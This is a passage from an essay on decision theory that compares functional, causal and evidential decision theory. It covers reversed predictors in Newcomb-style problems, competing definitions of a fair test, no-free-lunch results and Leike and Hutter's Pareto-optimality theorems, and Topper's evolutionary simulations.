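and so when f is greater than about 0.5003. If six encounters in ten are with Newcomb's predictor, one-boxers average $598,000 and two-boxers $402,600. If it is four in ten, one-boxers average $402,000 and two-boxers $598,400. Ordinary choices, in which the theories tie, make no difference to the ranking. Someone might make a million ordinary choices for every mind reader she meets, and it would still be the mix of mind readers that decided which habit paid better.

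One-boxers who meet the reversed predictor can say what Joyce's Rachel said about Newcomb's problem, that there was never a million for them to take. They also made no mistake in accepting the box, since all the theories advise it. A defender of FDT who dismisses this loss needs to explain why Rachel can't dismiss hers in the same way.

FDT also benefits when its follower knows the mix of mind readers she will meet. Suppose she knows that six in ten are reversed predictors. Their forecasts depend on what her procedure outputs in Newcomb's problem, so FDT tells her to take them into account. Two-boxing then has the higher average payoff, so she takes both boxes. If most are Newcomb's predictors, she takes one. She seems able to match the better habit whatever the mix, whereas a causalist facing Newcomb's predictor takes both boxes regardless.

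This doesn't rescue the claim that FDT could win everywhere. The reversed predictor could instead pay people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem *if they had never heard of him*. An FDT follower would have taken one box, and learning about him now doesn't change that. Or he could pay people for following EDT, in which case no choice the FDT follower makes will help her.

### What critics of FDT make of this

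In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses the argument against the claim that followers of FDT do better. He allows, for the sake of argument, that we might judge a theory as an engineer would when designing an agent to score well over its whole lifetime. Even then, FDT might not do best. Someone could be set on punishing agents who use it, giving them only bad and worse options while giving followers of CDT excellent ones. An engineer who knew this would be wise not to build an FDT agent.

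A commenter called artifax replied that FDT can make an agent's decisions as good as possible but cannot change which theory she started out with. No theory can protect its followers from someone who hates that theory, artifax argued, so the example doesn't count against FDT. This is correct if we read Schwarz as accusing FDT of a special defect. But he only needs the weaker conclusion that FDT's success depends on the environment, which artifax grants.

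The blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes further in a 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The essay's examples of worlds that are bad for FDT include the actual one, where academic philosophers will think you silly if you adopt the theory, and a country whose government tortures anyone who believes it. It also describes a reversed predictor much like the one above. Bentham's Bulldog anticipates the complaint that such cases are unfair, and answers that Newcomb's problem is unfair "in precisely this way", because it too ties people's money to their judgements about a decision problem.

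"Precisely" is too strong, because the cases differ. Newcomb's predictor pays people for the choice they are about to make in his own problem, the reversed predictor pays them for a choice in a different problem, and the torturers care only about what people believe. These differences may or may not matter.

The essay's next and more damaging point is that each theory can claim to win by the measure it recommends. A defender of FDT could say that it gets people the most utility of the kind that depends on their decision procedure. But a causalist can say that CDT gets them the most of the kind their acts cause, and an evidentialist can make the matching claim for EDT. If all three are right, none of these wins should sway a neutral judge.

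Bentham's Bulldog also claims that EDT does better on average in the smoking lesion case, because its followers are less likely to smoke and so are healthier. But as in the case of Joe and his father's disease, avoiding the act makes nobody healthier, so EDT's followers would be healthier on average only if the lesion made people less likely to follow EDT.

Every decision theory loses in some conceivable world, so losing in one can't refute a theory. Some theories may still be better than others, and performance may still matter. A causalist can't excuse her losses in Newcomb's problem just by pointing out that every theory loses somewhere. She would still have to show that these losses are more like being tortured for her beliefs than like making a bad choice.

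We can still ask which theory does best within some class of problems, and the answer can be clear. In the examples we have seen, FDT never averages less than CDT when predictors respond only to the choice the agent is now making and the agent knows how they work. We can also give each problem a weight and ask which theory does best on average. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to do this informally when they dismiss the alphabetical rule because it gives bad answers in *most* other problems.

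But there is more than one way to weight problems. In his reply to artifax, Schwarz grants that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He prefers to compare the theories' results over many different problems, without asking how anyone came to face them. In the transparent Newcomb problem, someone who sees two full boxes gets $1,000 more by following CDT than by following FDT, and someone who sees an empty second box gets the same either way. CDT is therefore ahead if we count each situation once, but FDT is far ahead if we count situations as often as each theory's followers encounter them, because followers of CDT almost never see two full boxes. Schwarz says he can't prove that his test is more adequate.

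### Searching boxes and pressing buttons

Computer scientists have proved related results about search and learning. The best known are David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems from the 1990s.

Suppose each of three closed boxes contains either a dollar or nothing, and someone wants to find a dollar by opening as few boxes as possible. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. Whatever order she opens them in, she finds a dollar in the first box in four of the eight cases, within two boxes in six, and within three in seven. Choosing the second box based on what was in the first doesn't help. Any method that is quicker than another in some cases is slower in others, and their averages over the eight cases are the same.

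The theorems establish this for search methods in general, so long as we give equal weight to every possible way of filling the boxes. That condition is hard to meet in life. If the searcher learns that the left-hand box is full more often than the others, she should open it first, and the methods no longer tie. The argument about mind readers shows only that each decision theory loses to its rivals in some world, not that all of them have the same average, but it doesn't need equal weights. The mind reader also responds to the person in front of him, whereas the contents of the boxes in the search problem don't depend on who opens them.

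A closer parallel comes from Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They study an agent that repeatedly acts, observes the result and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of actions and observations. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, however bad, is Pareto optimal if we count every environment a computer could simulate.

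The proof resembles the one about mind readers. Suppose someone claims that policy Y is at least as good as policy X everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then choose differently after some history. Suppose X presses the left button at that point and Y presses the right. We can construct an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses left, and 0 forever if it presses anything else. X does better than Y there, so the claim is false. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", since every policy has one in which it does better than a given rival. Their proof covered policies that never choose at random, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the result for every policy.

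A buddy environment rewards pressing the left button, whoever presses it and for whatever reason, so it involves no mind reading. We therefore can't avoid this result just by banning mind readers or by requiring that rewards depend only on what people do.

The theorem shows only that no fixed pattern of behaviour suits every world. Its agent doesn't know which environment it is in and follows the same policy in all of them. Someone following a decision theory, however, acts on beliefs about her situation. If we told followers of CDT, EDT and FDT that the left button brings a reward forever and the right button brings nothing, all of them would press left. So one way of responding to accurate beliefs might still suit every world. Mind readers rule this out, because accurate beliefs don't help against someone who has already decided to pay another theory's followers.

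*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier work on the same kind of agent, treats Pareto optimality as only a necessary condition for being optimal. It notes that a large gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few. To make such trades, we need to say how much each environment counts. One proposal gives more weight to environments that a shorter computer program can describe, then adds up a policy's weighted rewards.

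Leike and Hutter show that scores then depend heavily on the weights. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and we can make almost anything count as simple by choosing an odd enough machine. Suppose we put 99.9% of the weight on one environment, in which pressing left first leads to a reward of 1 forever and pressing right first leads to 0 forever. Policies that start with left score more than 0.999 and those that start with right score less than 0.001, whatever they do afterwards. By similar means, Leike and Hutter can bring any policy that a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, as close as they like to the highest possible score.

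So someone who is free to choose how much weight each kind of problem gets can choose which decision theory wins. A weighted average tests a decision theory only if the weights are set independently of which theory they favor, and the obvious way to do that is to weight each kind of problem by how often people face it.

### Spending a limited allowance

In the discussion under jaek's post, Vaniver asks what we gain by declaring a problem unfair, and suggests that we do it "to spend limited no free lunch points". No agent can do well in every world, so calling a problem unfair amounts to choosing it as one of the places where the agent will do badly. Vaniver therefore thinks it a good trade to do badly only in worlds that don't exist.

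One-boxers do badly with reversed predictors, which reward two-boxing, and two-boxers do badly with Newcomb's predictors. If there are no reversed predictors, one-boxers lose nothing by their habit. If there are no predictors of either kind, neither habit affects how much an agent earns.

Someone who relies on other people's restraint, such as an employer who leaves staff alone with the till, has a reason to look for people who would leave money behind. It is harder to see why anyone would reward a willingness to take both boxes, though a firm that wanted ruthless negotiators might. This is some reason to think that people reward restraint more often than they punish it. But it supports being trustworthy more than it supports one-boxing as such, because Newcomb's predictor gains nothing from people's restraint.

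Vaniver thinks a decision theory loses nothing by ignoring worlds that contradict themselves, but does lose something by ignoring worlds that are merely unlike ours. Worlds with reversed predictors are unlike ours but not contradictory, so a one-boxer has to argue that such predictors are rare.

Dismissing a world is dangerous because the agent could be wrong about it. Vaniver warned that a real mind reader can keep exploiting anyone who has ruled out mind reading altogether.

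Even a tiny probability can be enough to prevent this. Suppose an agent who follows EDT thinks there is one chance in a million that Newcomb's predictor is genuine and right 99% of the time, and that otherwise a coin toss decides whether he fills the box. She starts by taking both boxes. Each time she does this and finds the opaque box empty, the odds that he is genuine go up by a factor of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, because an empty box was 99% likely if he is genuine and 50% likely if he isn't. As we saw earlier, EDT recommends one-boxing once the probability that he is genuine exceeds about one in 980. She gets there after 11 empty boxes in a row, and from then on she takes one box and nearly always finds a million.

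An agent who starts out certain that the predictor has no skill will never change her mind, because each correct forecast multiplies her odds by 1.98, and zero multiplied by 1.98 is still zero. She could watch a thousand correct forecasts and put them all down to luck, earning an average of $979,000 less each time than a one-boxer.

Learning that a predictor is genuine doesn't help a causalist, who takes both boxes anyway. Giving the truth a small probability doesn't always protect other agents from bad assumptions either. The agent that Leike and Hutter study gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate, but they show that a bad choice of these probabilities can make it believe that leaving a certain routine will probably mean zero reward forever. As long as it expects the routine to yield more than some tiny amount, it never leaves, so it never learns that the belief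 is false. The agent in the Newcomb example doesn't have this problem, because she can see the empty boxes without changing what she does.

### An evolutionary contest

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, hoped to settle some of this by experiment rather than philosophical argument. He simulated a population in which followers of FDT and CDT compete for places. After each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, with high earners more likely to be copied, and removes 1%, with low earners more likely to be removed. It also gives 0.1% of agents a new type at random. Topper left out EDT because of its problems and its unpopularity.

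His first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 points each, and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents always defect, as CDT recommends, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its partner's type that is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperate only when the signal identifies their partner as another FDT agent. In the first generation they average 6.8 points, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and over 750 generations they take over the population.

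Followers of FDT need a good enough signal. When the signal was right only 60% of the time, FDT recommended defecting against everyone, so its followers did no better than the causalists. At around 65% they began to win. They could also win after starting out heavily outnumbered, but largely because some agents changed type at random. While followers of FDT were rare, they defected too and earned the same as other defectors. Random changes gradually made them more common, and they began to cooperate when the two groups were about equal in size. When Topper switched off these changes, the causalists kept their majority of about nine to one.

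The second game is the transparent Newcomb problem, with $10,000 in place of the million and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Followers of FDT average 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $9,910 per round. Causalists average 0.01 × $11,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,100, and they soon die out. Topper then chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, keeping the accuracy above one half. FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs. If the predictor is too inaccurate or the prizes are too similar, FDT also recommends taking both boxes, and the theories tie.

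In the third game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to get as close as possible to two-thirds of the average. A third of the players guess at random, so their guesses average 50. Topper's followers of FDT assume that they will all guess the same number. His causalists ignore one another and estimate the average from the other two groups. In the first round, the causalists guess 23.68 and the followers of FDT guess 21.05, which is two-thirds of the average.

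This result depends on how Topper modelled CDT, and he admits that his version may be rather shallow. Under CDT, a player's guess doesn't *affect* other people's guesses, but she can still have accurate beliefs about them, and a causalist can expect other causalists to reason as she does. If Topper's causalists had expected this, both groups would have guessed 20. The average would then have been (50 + 20 + 20)/3 = 30, two-thirds of which is 20, so neither group would have had an advantage.

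The other two games model CDT more fairly, but in both, somebody responds to an agent's type or choice in a way that favours followers of FDT. None of the games has a reversed predictor. Suppose we added one to the second game, so that for every round with the original predictor, each agent also met someone who paid $10,000 to those he expected to take both boxes in that game. If he were also right 99% of the time and the agents chose as they did before, a follower of FDT would average $9,910 + $100 = $10,010 over the two rounds and a causalist $1,100 + $9,900 = $11,000, so the causalists would now multiply faster.

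Topper argues that his games resemble ordinary life, since people can read each other to some extent and treat people better when they seem trustworthy. If he is right, we have a reason to prefer his mix of games to one that includes reversed predictors. But that reason comes from facts about people that Topper assumes in his simulation.

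## Which problems would be a fair test?

If every theory loses in some conceivable world, anyone who wants to judge theories by their winnings has to say which problems count. Defenders of FDT say that only fair problems count. A government that tortures people for accepting FDT plainly isn't testing the theory. It is harder to find a principle that excludes this case, and to determine whether that principle also excludes Newcomb's problem.

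### Three definitions

Yudkowsky made an early attempt to define a fair test in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Timeless decision theory (TDT) is the forerunner of FDT and recommends one-boxing for much the same reason. Yudkowsky wanted it to do as well as possible in what he called decision-determined problems. According to a commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 blog post by drnickbone, Yudkowsky's idea of a fair test is based only on what you do and what others predict you will do, not on what you are. *Decision Theories*, a 2012 introduction to the subject, likewise calls Newcomb's problem fair because the outcome depends only on what the simulated agent does, whatever process led to it.

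Yudkowsky and Soares later required that the agent's beliefs be accurate and that the outcome depend only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They think that saying agents can't choose their decision procedure is very different from saying they can't choose what they do. A version of the definition that Schwarz quotes in *On Functional Decision Theory* mentions the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". The transparent Newcomb problem needs this addition to count as fair, since an agent who sees an empty box is poor because of what she would have done if it had been full.

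Greene calls a problem *theory-extensional* if its conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory, and *theory-intensional* if they do. Greene counts only theory-extensional problems as fair tests. We can't learn how well CDT works from a problem in which a demon kills its followers, just as we can't learn how well a flu treatment works from a trial in which somebody poisoned every patient who received it. Greene also requires that the agent have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to think things through.

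Here is how the definitions sort five examples, if we take their wording literally:

| Who gets paid | Yudkowsky (2010) | Yudkowsky and Soares | Greene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of CDT get $10, others nothing | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Anyone whose brain scan shows that she doesn't follow CDT | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Predicted one-boxers, in Newcomb's problem | Fair | Fair | Fair |
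| Anyone who would take both boxes in a different problem | Fair | Unfair | Fair |
| Anyone who acts unlike a particular agent | Fair | Fair | Fair |

The fourth row is the reversed predictor, who pays people for what they would choose in Newcomb's problem. He bases the payment on a choice, not a theory, so his problem would pass as fair without the words "in the dilemma at hand". Greene's test is the most permissive and even admits Wells's Bluecomb, where the million goes to people with blue eyes. This is harmless because no decision theory changes anyone's eye colour.

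The brain scan is unfair because it pays people according to the theory they follow, not because it reads their minds. A predictor might scan for CDT because its followers usually take both boxes. If everyone he met had the usual preferences and followed a theory exactly, he would make the same payments as Newcomb's predictor. We can tell the two apart only by imagining someone unusual, such as a follower of CDT who has promised her mother to take one box and cares more about the promise than about $1,000. Newcomb's predictor would pay her, but the scanner wouldn't. So whether a problem is fair can depend on how it would treat people who never face it.

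### Unbeatable by construction

If we accept that only behaviour should affect payoffs, we can easily describe a rule that no theory can beat. Let V(π) be the average payoff of an agent whose policy, or complete plan of action, is π. The rule is to adopt the policy with the highest V. An agent who follows any other theory also has some policy, and that policy's V can't be higher.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, there are four policies:

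| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

An agent who picks from this table gets $990,010 on average, and no agent does better, whatever her reasons for choosing. FDT is close to this rule, since the version Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer selects a whole policy and then looks up what it prescribes. They also say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. If "fair" means that V determines everything, no such problem exists.

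Causalists won't accept this scoring because V credits a policy with the predictor's response to it, and the dispute is over whether an agent deserves that credit. A causalist can choose a different scoring rule under which no theory beats CDT. If the rule gives every agent the same probability of facing a full box, as CDT's own calculation does, taking both boxes always scores $1,000 more than taking one. Both arguments are valid, but each shows only that a theory is the best at maximising the quantity it is defined to maximise.

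Another weakness of the argument from V is that it assumes a given policy has the same V for everybody. This objection doesn't depend on siding with the causalist.

### A prize for acting unlike Fiona

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in a footnote where this assumption fails. Fiona follows FDT and Carl follows CDT. Someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy.

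Suppose there are two buttons, and a player wins $100 by pressing the one that the copy doesn't press. If the copy presses left, Carl can press right and win. Fiona can't win with either button, because the copy presses whatever she presses. Pressing right is therefore worth $100 to Carl but nothing to Fiona.

No rule of the game mentions FDT, and the player's payoff depends on which button she presses, so the game seems to pass all three tests. Yudkowsky and Soares still think it is intuitively unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her result with Carl's in the corresponding game, where the prize is for acting unlike Carl. Fiona and Carl would each get nothing in one game and could win $100 in the other.

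That seems a sensible repair, but it needs a general way to find the matching game, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't have one. Without it, a causalist could ask for the same treatment in Newcomb's problem. She could say that Newcomb's problem is unfair to Carl and the reversed predictor is unfair to Fiona, so we should compare Carl's result in one with Fiona's in the other. Their definition excludes the reversed predictor, but it doesn't exclude the Fiona game, which they set aside on intuition.

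### A simulation of somebody else

drnickbone's post has more elaborate problems of this kind. In the first, the predictor puts $1,000 in one box as usual. He has already simulated an agent who follows TDT facing this very problem, and he filled the other box with $1,000,000 only if the simulated agent took that box alone. He made no prediction about the person now choosing.

A follower of TDT reasons, as she would in Newcomb's problem, that the simulated agent decides as she does. She therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Everyone else can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so the million is there. They take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Even EDT recommends taking both, because an evidentialist's choice is no evidence of how a follower of TDT chose. If the small prize were nearly a million, the others would get almost twice as much as followers of TDT.

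In the second problem there are ten numbered boxes, and the player may open only one. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box that a simulated follower of TDT is least likely to open, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. A follower of TDT does best by opening each box with a probability of one tenth. The money is then in box 1, and she wins $100,000 on average. Anyone else can work this out and open box 1 to get the full $1,000,000.

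drnickbone contrasts these problems with one he calls Discrimination, in which the predictor leaves a box empty if he detects that the player follows TDT. In his own problems, the predictor doesn't check the player's theory at all, and she gets whatever is in the boxes she picks. One commenter remarked that they count as fair by Yudkowsky's definition but behave like unfair ones.

Another commenter objected that followers of TDT don't face the same problem as everyone else. Other players know they are not the simulated agent, but a follower of TDT can't be sure of that. Her uncertainty comes from the theory she follows, not from anything she decides. This is a good diagnosis, but as someone replied, the definition doesn't capture this kind of unfairness.

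Several people looked for a way to avoid this problem. Suppose two programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for their names, which appear in a comment in their code. If the predictor reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob knows that he wasn't simulated and can safely take both boxes. drnickbone worried that programs that distinguish themselves this easily would stop cooperating with each other in a prisoner's dilemma. Other commenters replied that Alice and Bob are in symmetric positions there, since each faces a program with the other name, so they could still recognise that they will choose alike. Even so, for each exact version of TDT, there is still a problem in which the predictor simulates that version and its rivals do better.

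A further variant gives every theory the same treatment. The predictor tosses a coin and simulates a follower of CDT if it lands heads and a follower of TDT if it lands tails. He fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. Each theory's average depends on what both theories recommend:

| | The other theory takes one box | The other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
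| Take both boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT recommends one box and CDT recommends both, so TDT's followers average $500,000 and CDT's followers average $501,000. Yet each theory's followers would average $499,000 more if their theory recommended one box than if it recommended both, whatever the other theory recommends. CDT's followers therefore give up $499,000 and finish only $1,000 ahead, and they are ahead only because TDT's recommendation of one box fills their boxes half the time.

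"Winning" is therefore ambiguous between getting as much as you can and getting more than anyone else. The commenter who described this variant suggested that what matters is whether the best you can do in a problem is also the best anyone can do, rather than whether the problem is fair. This would explain what is wrong with the Fiona game, since Fiona gets as much as she can but Carl can get more. But a causalist thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where Rachel took the most she could have got and Irene was offered more.

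### When the agent can read the predictor

In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can work out all of the predictor's reasoning, including his forecast, but he can follow only fairly simple arguments about her. Suppose she works out his forecast, treats it as settled, and takes both boxes whatever it is. That argument is simple enough for him to follow, so he predicts her choice and leaves the opaque box empty, and she gets $1,000. A simpler agent who always takes only the opaque box gets $1 million.

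Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (a relative of FDT that chooses whole policies), connects this with bargaining. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. A human who knows that her opponent can predict her writes 9. The opponent foresees this, and its best response is to write 1, so the better predictor gets $1 and the human gets $9.

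These rules look fair because they don't refer to anyone's theory, but their payoffs are not a function of policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Newcomb's predictor doesn't care how or why people take one box "so long as you one-box predictably". However, how an agent reasons can affect whether it is predictable. Suppose two agents will both certainly take one box, one after a short argument and the other after an argument too long for the predictor to follow. If he pays only when he is sure, only the first agent gets the million, though both have the same policy.

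That could be a reason to exclude the problem, and someone in an online discussion proposed doing so, arguing that a theory that did well on such problems would do badly on others. Wei Dai doubted it. He saw no sign that solving the problem required doing worse on others, and asked why anyone would define a class of problems that leaves it out. He argued that if one theory did well on problems like this and another did well on all the rest, we could combine them into a theory under which the agent first works out which kind of problem it faces.

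This argument is a little hasty, because the weak predictor would then have to foresee what the combined theory does, and that theory is more complicated than either of its parts. His doubt still seems reasonable. Fiona cannot win the game built around her copy, but the agent who can read her predictor loses because of how she uses that ability. A better theory might tell her to use it differently, so calling the problem unfair could excuse a fixable failure.

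### Depends in what sense?

Schwarz objects that each decision theory has its own account of what it means for an outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour.

If a fair problem is one whose outcome depends only on the agent's choice, and "depends" means evidential dependence, Schwarz says that EDT will often do better than FDT, and evidentialists will call that the right standard. Causalists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which is outside the agent's control. Schwarz can vaguely see a third reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, though not all, but he calls it "very special and peculiar" and tailored to FDT. He concludes that we have no independent criterion by which FDT always does better.

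Taken literally, the causal standard would make nearly every problem unfair, because outcomes nearly always depend on something the agent doesn't control. A student's exam result, for example, depends on which questions the examiner set. The causalist presumably means that such things should not vary with the theory people follow, which is Wells's demand for equal opportunities. The examiner sets the same questions for everyone, whereas Newcomb's predictor fills the box for followers of EDT and FDT and leaves it empty for causalists. The revised standard is as precise as the definition Yudkowsky and Soares give, and it excludes Newcomb's problem, the one they most want to include.

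Bentham's Bulldog makes the same charge in a 2026 essay, saying that each theory wins by its own measure. One commenter replied that people call problems like the essay's unfair because anyone can invent one against any theory, and that FDT is supposed to win only in fair problems. This answers the essay's example involving torturers but not the charge itself, because Bentham's Bulldog denies that Newcomb's problem is fair.

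Readers of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a blog post responding to Bentham's Bulldog, raised the same objection. One said that usefulness is a causal notion, so Newcomb's predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option in their situation. Another matched each theory with a class of fair problems, defined by whether outcomes depend on the decision evidentially, causally or logically.

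The choice of meaning also affects whether FDT is the unbeatable rule. If a predictor reads faces, and people's expressions reliably reveal what they will do, then one-boxers average more, and a rule that picks the policy with the highest average takes one box. But as a commenter on the post argued about human predictors, someone who reads your face is not running your algorithm, so FDT may not treat the forecast as depending on your decision. It would then recommend taking both boxes and earn less than the rule that was supposed to vindicate it. FDT's defenders could call the problem unfair because a facial expression isn't behaviour in the dilemma, or they could broaden FDT's notion of dependence to include facial expressions, but they would need to say which before checking which rule wins.

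### What the definitions take for granted

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends the restriction to fair problems by spelling out four assumptions behind it:

- The agent gets to make decisions.
- Predictors can simulate her perfectly.
- She knows everything about the situation in advance, including which simulations of her there might be.
- Predictors have access only to her simulated actions, not to her decision theory.

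Whether a problem is a fair test depends mostly on what the agent is assumed to know. In "Newcomb's Revenge", the post's version of the reversed predictor, a follower of FDT who knows about the predictor can take both boxes and win the million. She loses only if the simulated agent believes it is facing an ordinary Newcomb's problem, so a fair test must give the simulated agent accurate beliefs too.

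Readers found this puzzling because a simulated agent that sees Newcomb's problem, and knows that the real agent is facing Newcomb's Revenge, can infer that it is the simulation. The post's author replied with an example in which an agent might face either of two problems. One is a small Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $1,000. The other pays her $1 billion if she is disposed to take both boxes in the small one. If she cares equally about the two problems, FDT recommends taking both boxes in the small one, although it would recommend taking one box if that problem were the only one she might face. The author concluded that a problem has no answer in isolation, and that we must first say which problems the agent might face and how much each one counts.

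This admission matters because Yudkowsky and Soares's definition relies on the phrase "in the dilemma at hand", and it seems that someone has to decide where one dilemma ends and the next begins. If we describe the two problems as parts of one large dilemma, payment for a choice in the small problem is payment for behaviour in the dilemma at hand, and the reversed predictor becomes fair.

Accurate beliefs could even remove the disagreement that the test was meant to settle. Another reader pointed out that an agent who can't tell whether she is the simulation has a *causal* reason to take one box, because the simulated agent's choice does cause the predictor to fill the real one. Let s be her probability that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares about the real agent's money as if it were her own. CDT then recommends taking one box when

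s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

and so when s is greater than 1/1,001. To keep CDT and FDT apart, the description of the problem has to let her know that she is real, or make the predictor use some method that doesn't involve anyone who might be her.

The post also has an argument for ignoring unfair problems instead of banning them. For Newcomb's Revenge there is a mirror image, "Newcomb's Apology", which pays the million to those who would take one box in Newcomb's problem. For a being who pays followers of CDT there is another who pays followers of FDT. Say that Newcomb's problem has weight n, that Revenge and Apology have weight r each, and that the two beings with favourite theories have weight h each. With perfect predictors and the simulated agent kept in the dark, the scores are:

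FDT: n × $1,000,000 + r × ($1,000 + $1,001,000) + h × ($0 + $1,000,000)

CDT: n × $1,000 + r × ($1,001,000 + $1,000) + h × ($1,000,000 + $0)

Everything after the first term is the same for both, so FDT is ahead by n × $999,000.

But mirror-image problems cancel out only if we give them equal weight. If Revenge's weight exceeded Apology's by a little more than n, CDT would be ahead. Two problems may look symmetrical without being equally common or important.

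A better argument starts from a commenter's observation on the post that FDT stops recommending one-boxing in situations where it is clearly a bad decision. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box only for people he expects to take both boxes in *this* problem. This is the mirror image of Newcomb's problem within the class that Yudkowsky and Soares call fair. If he is right 99% of the time, two-boxing averages $991,000, and all three theories recommend it. So reversing Newcomb's problem doesn't make FDT lose the way CDT loses in the original. The restriction to the dilemma at hand therefore does more than exclude FDT's defeats, since it describes a kind of world in which FDT adapts to the predictor and CDT does not. This still doesn't show that we should reward the ability to adapt.

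### Could a definition be both precise and neutral?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that a theory may match or beat all its rivals in fair problems, if somebody can define fairness precisely. Greene suspects that no theory is best in every appropriate problem, even by his own permissive standard.

Wei Dai has suggested counting a problem as fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. This criterion favours no particular theory, but it is vague, and someone replied to him that the real world can be unfair. Every precise definition has to specify what an outcome may depend on, and that specification relies on some theory's view of dependence.

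If we admitted only problems that are fair by everyone's standard, everyone could accept the result, but CDT, EDT and FDT would always tie. In such a problem, the outcome must depend on the agent's choice in the same way whether we read "depends" causally, evidentially or in FDT's sense. The three theories read the "if" in the formula for expected utility in these same three ways. Where the readings agree, each option has the same value under all three theories, so they recommend the same act.

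## What is being scored: a choice, a disposition or a whole theory?

Two people can agree that a problem is fair and on how much everyone in it wins, but disagree about what the winnings measure. Irene, who refuses the psychologist's thousand-dollar bill on Monday, has a million in her account. We could credit the million to her choice on Monday, to the kind of person she already was when he made his prediction on Friday, or to the decision theory she follows. Greene thinks the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers is best understood as one about whether to test choices or theories.

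### Decision problems as experiments

Greene compares testing a decision theory to testing a drug. A researcher gives the drug to some patients and not to others, keeps everything else the same, and counts how many recover. The drug is the independent variable, which she changes, and recovery is the dependent variable, which she measures. In decision theory, the dependent variable is how much an agent gets of what she values. Nobody has to run the experiment, because its result follows from the description of the problem.

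Greene, following the economist Thomas Schelling, starts from results, whereas decision theorists more often start from axioms that seem self-evident and accept whatever follows from them. Suppose two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they say the same thing. According to standard game theory, they should pick at random, which wins half the time. In practice, a large majority of people say "heads". If four in five do, a pair will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Schelling held that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, "whatever its rationalization".

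There is an obstacle to doing this in general. What it is rational to do depends on what the agent believes, but an experiment measures what actually happens. In Nozick's story, for example, you have enormous confidence in the predictor, and nothing follows from your confidence about how much money anyone gets. Greene deals with this in three steps:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the decision requires, including what she thinks depends on what.
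2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that her mistakes can't influence the results.
3. Work out how well different choices, or different kinds of decision maker, do on average in that situation.

He calls the imagined situation an idealised experimental resolution. If the agent is 99% confident that the predictor is right, whichever way she chooses, we imagine a predictor who is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. The familiar figures of $990,000 for one-boxers and $11,000 for two-boxers are the average winnings in this situation.

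We still have to decide what to vary. If we vary the act, we hold fixed everything the act doesn't affect, including the contents of the opaque box, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If we instead vary the theory, we give some agents a theory that recommends one-boxing and others one that recommends two-boxing, let the predictor examine them all, and compare their winnings. Agents with the one-boxing theory nearly always get $1,000,000, and the others nearly always get $1,000.

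An evidentialist can run another experiment, which varies the act but doesn't control for the prediction. It measures a correlation instead of an effect. The three experiments favour these choices:

| What we vary | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes full | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, holding fixed whatever it doesn't affect | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Smoke |
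| The act, holding fixed only what it gives no evidence about | Take one box | Take both boxes | Abstain |
| The theory, holding fixed whatever it doesn't affect | Take one box | Take one box | Smoke |

The rows match the advice of CDT, EDT and FDT. The tickle defence, if it works, would change EDT's "abstain" to "smoke". Greene emphasises that someone who cares only about causes and effects can still one-box, if she considers the effects of following a theory. He therefore regards the usual argument about how to define expected utility as a distraction. An evidentialist won't agree, since she compares acts, as a causalist does, and still gets a different answer. But Greene's diagnosis fits the argument between CDT and FDT well.

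### Who does better with the lesion?

Greene thinks that a theory designed for success should recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. There, the agent believes that neither her choice nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion. If we suppose that her beliefs are accurate, the lesion arises independently of both, so abstaining would only deprive her of the pleasure of smoking.

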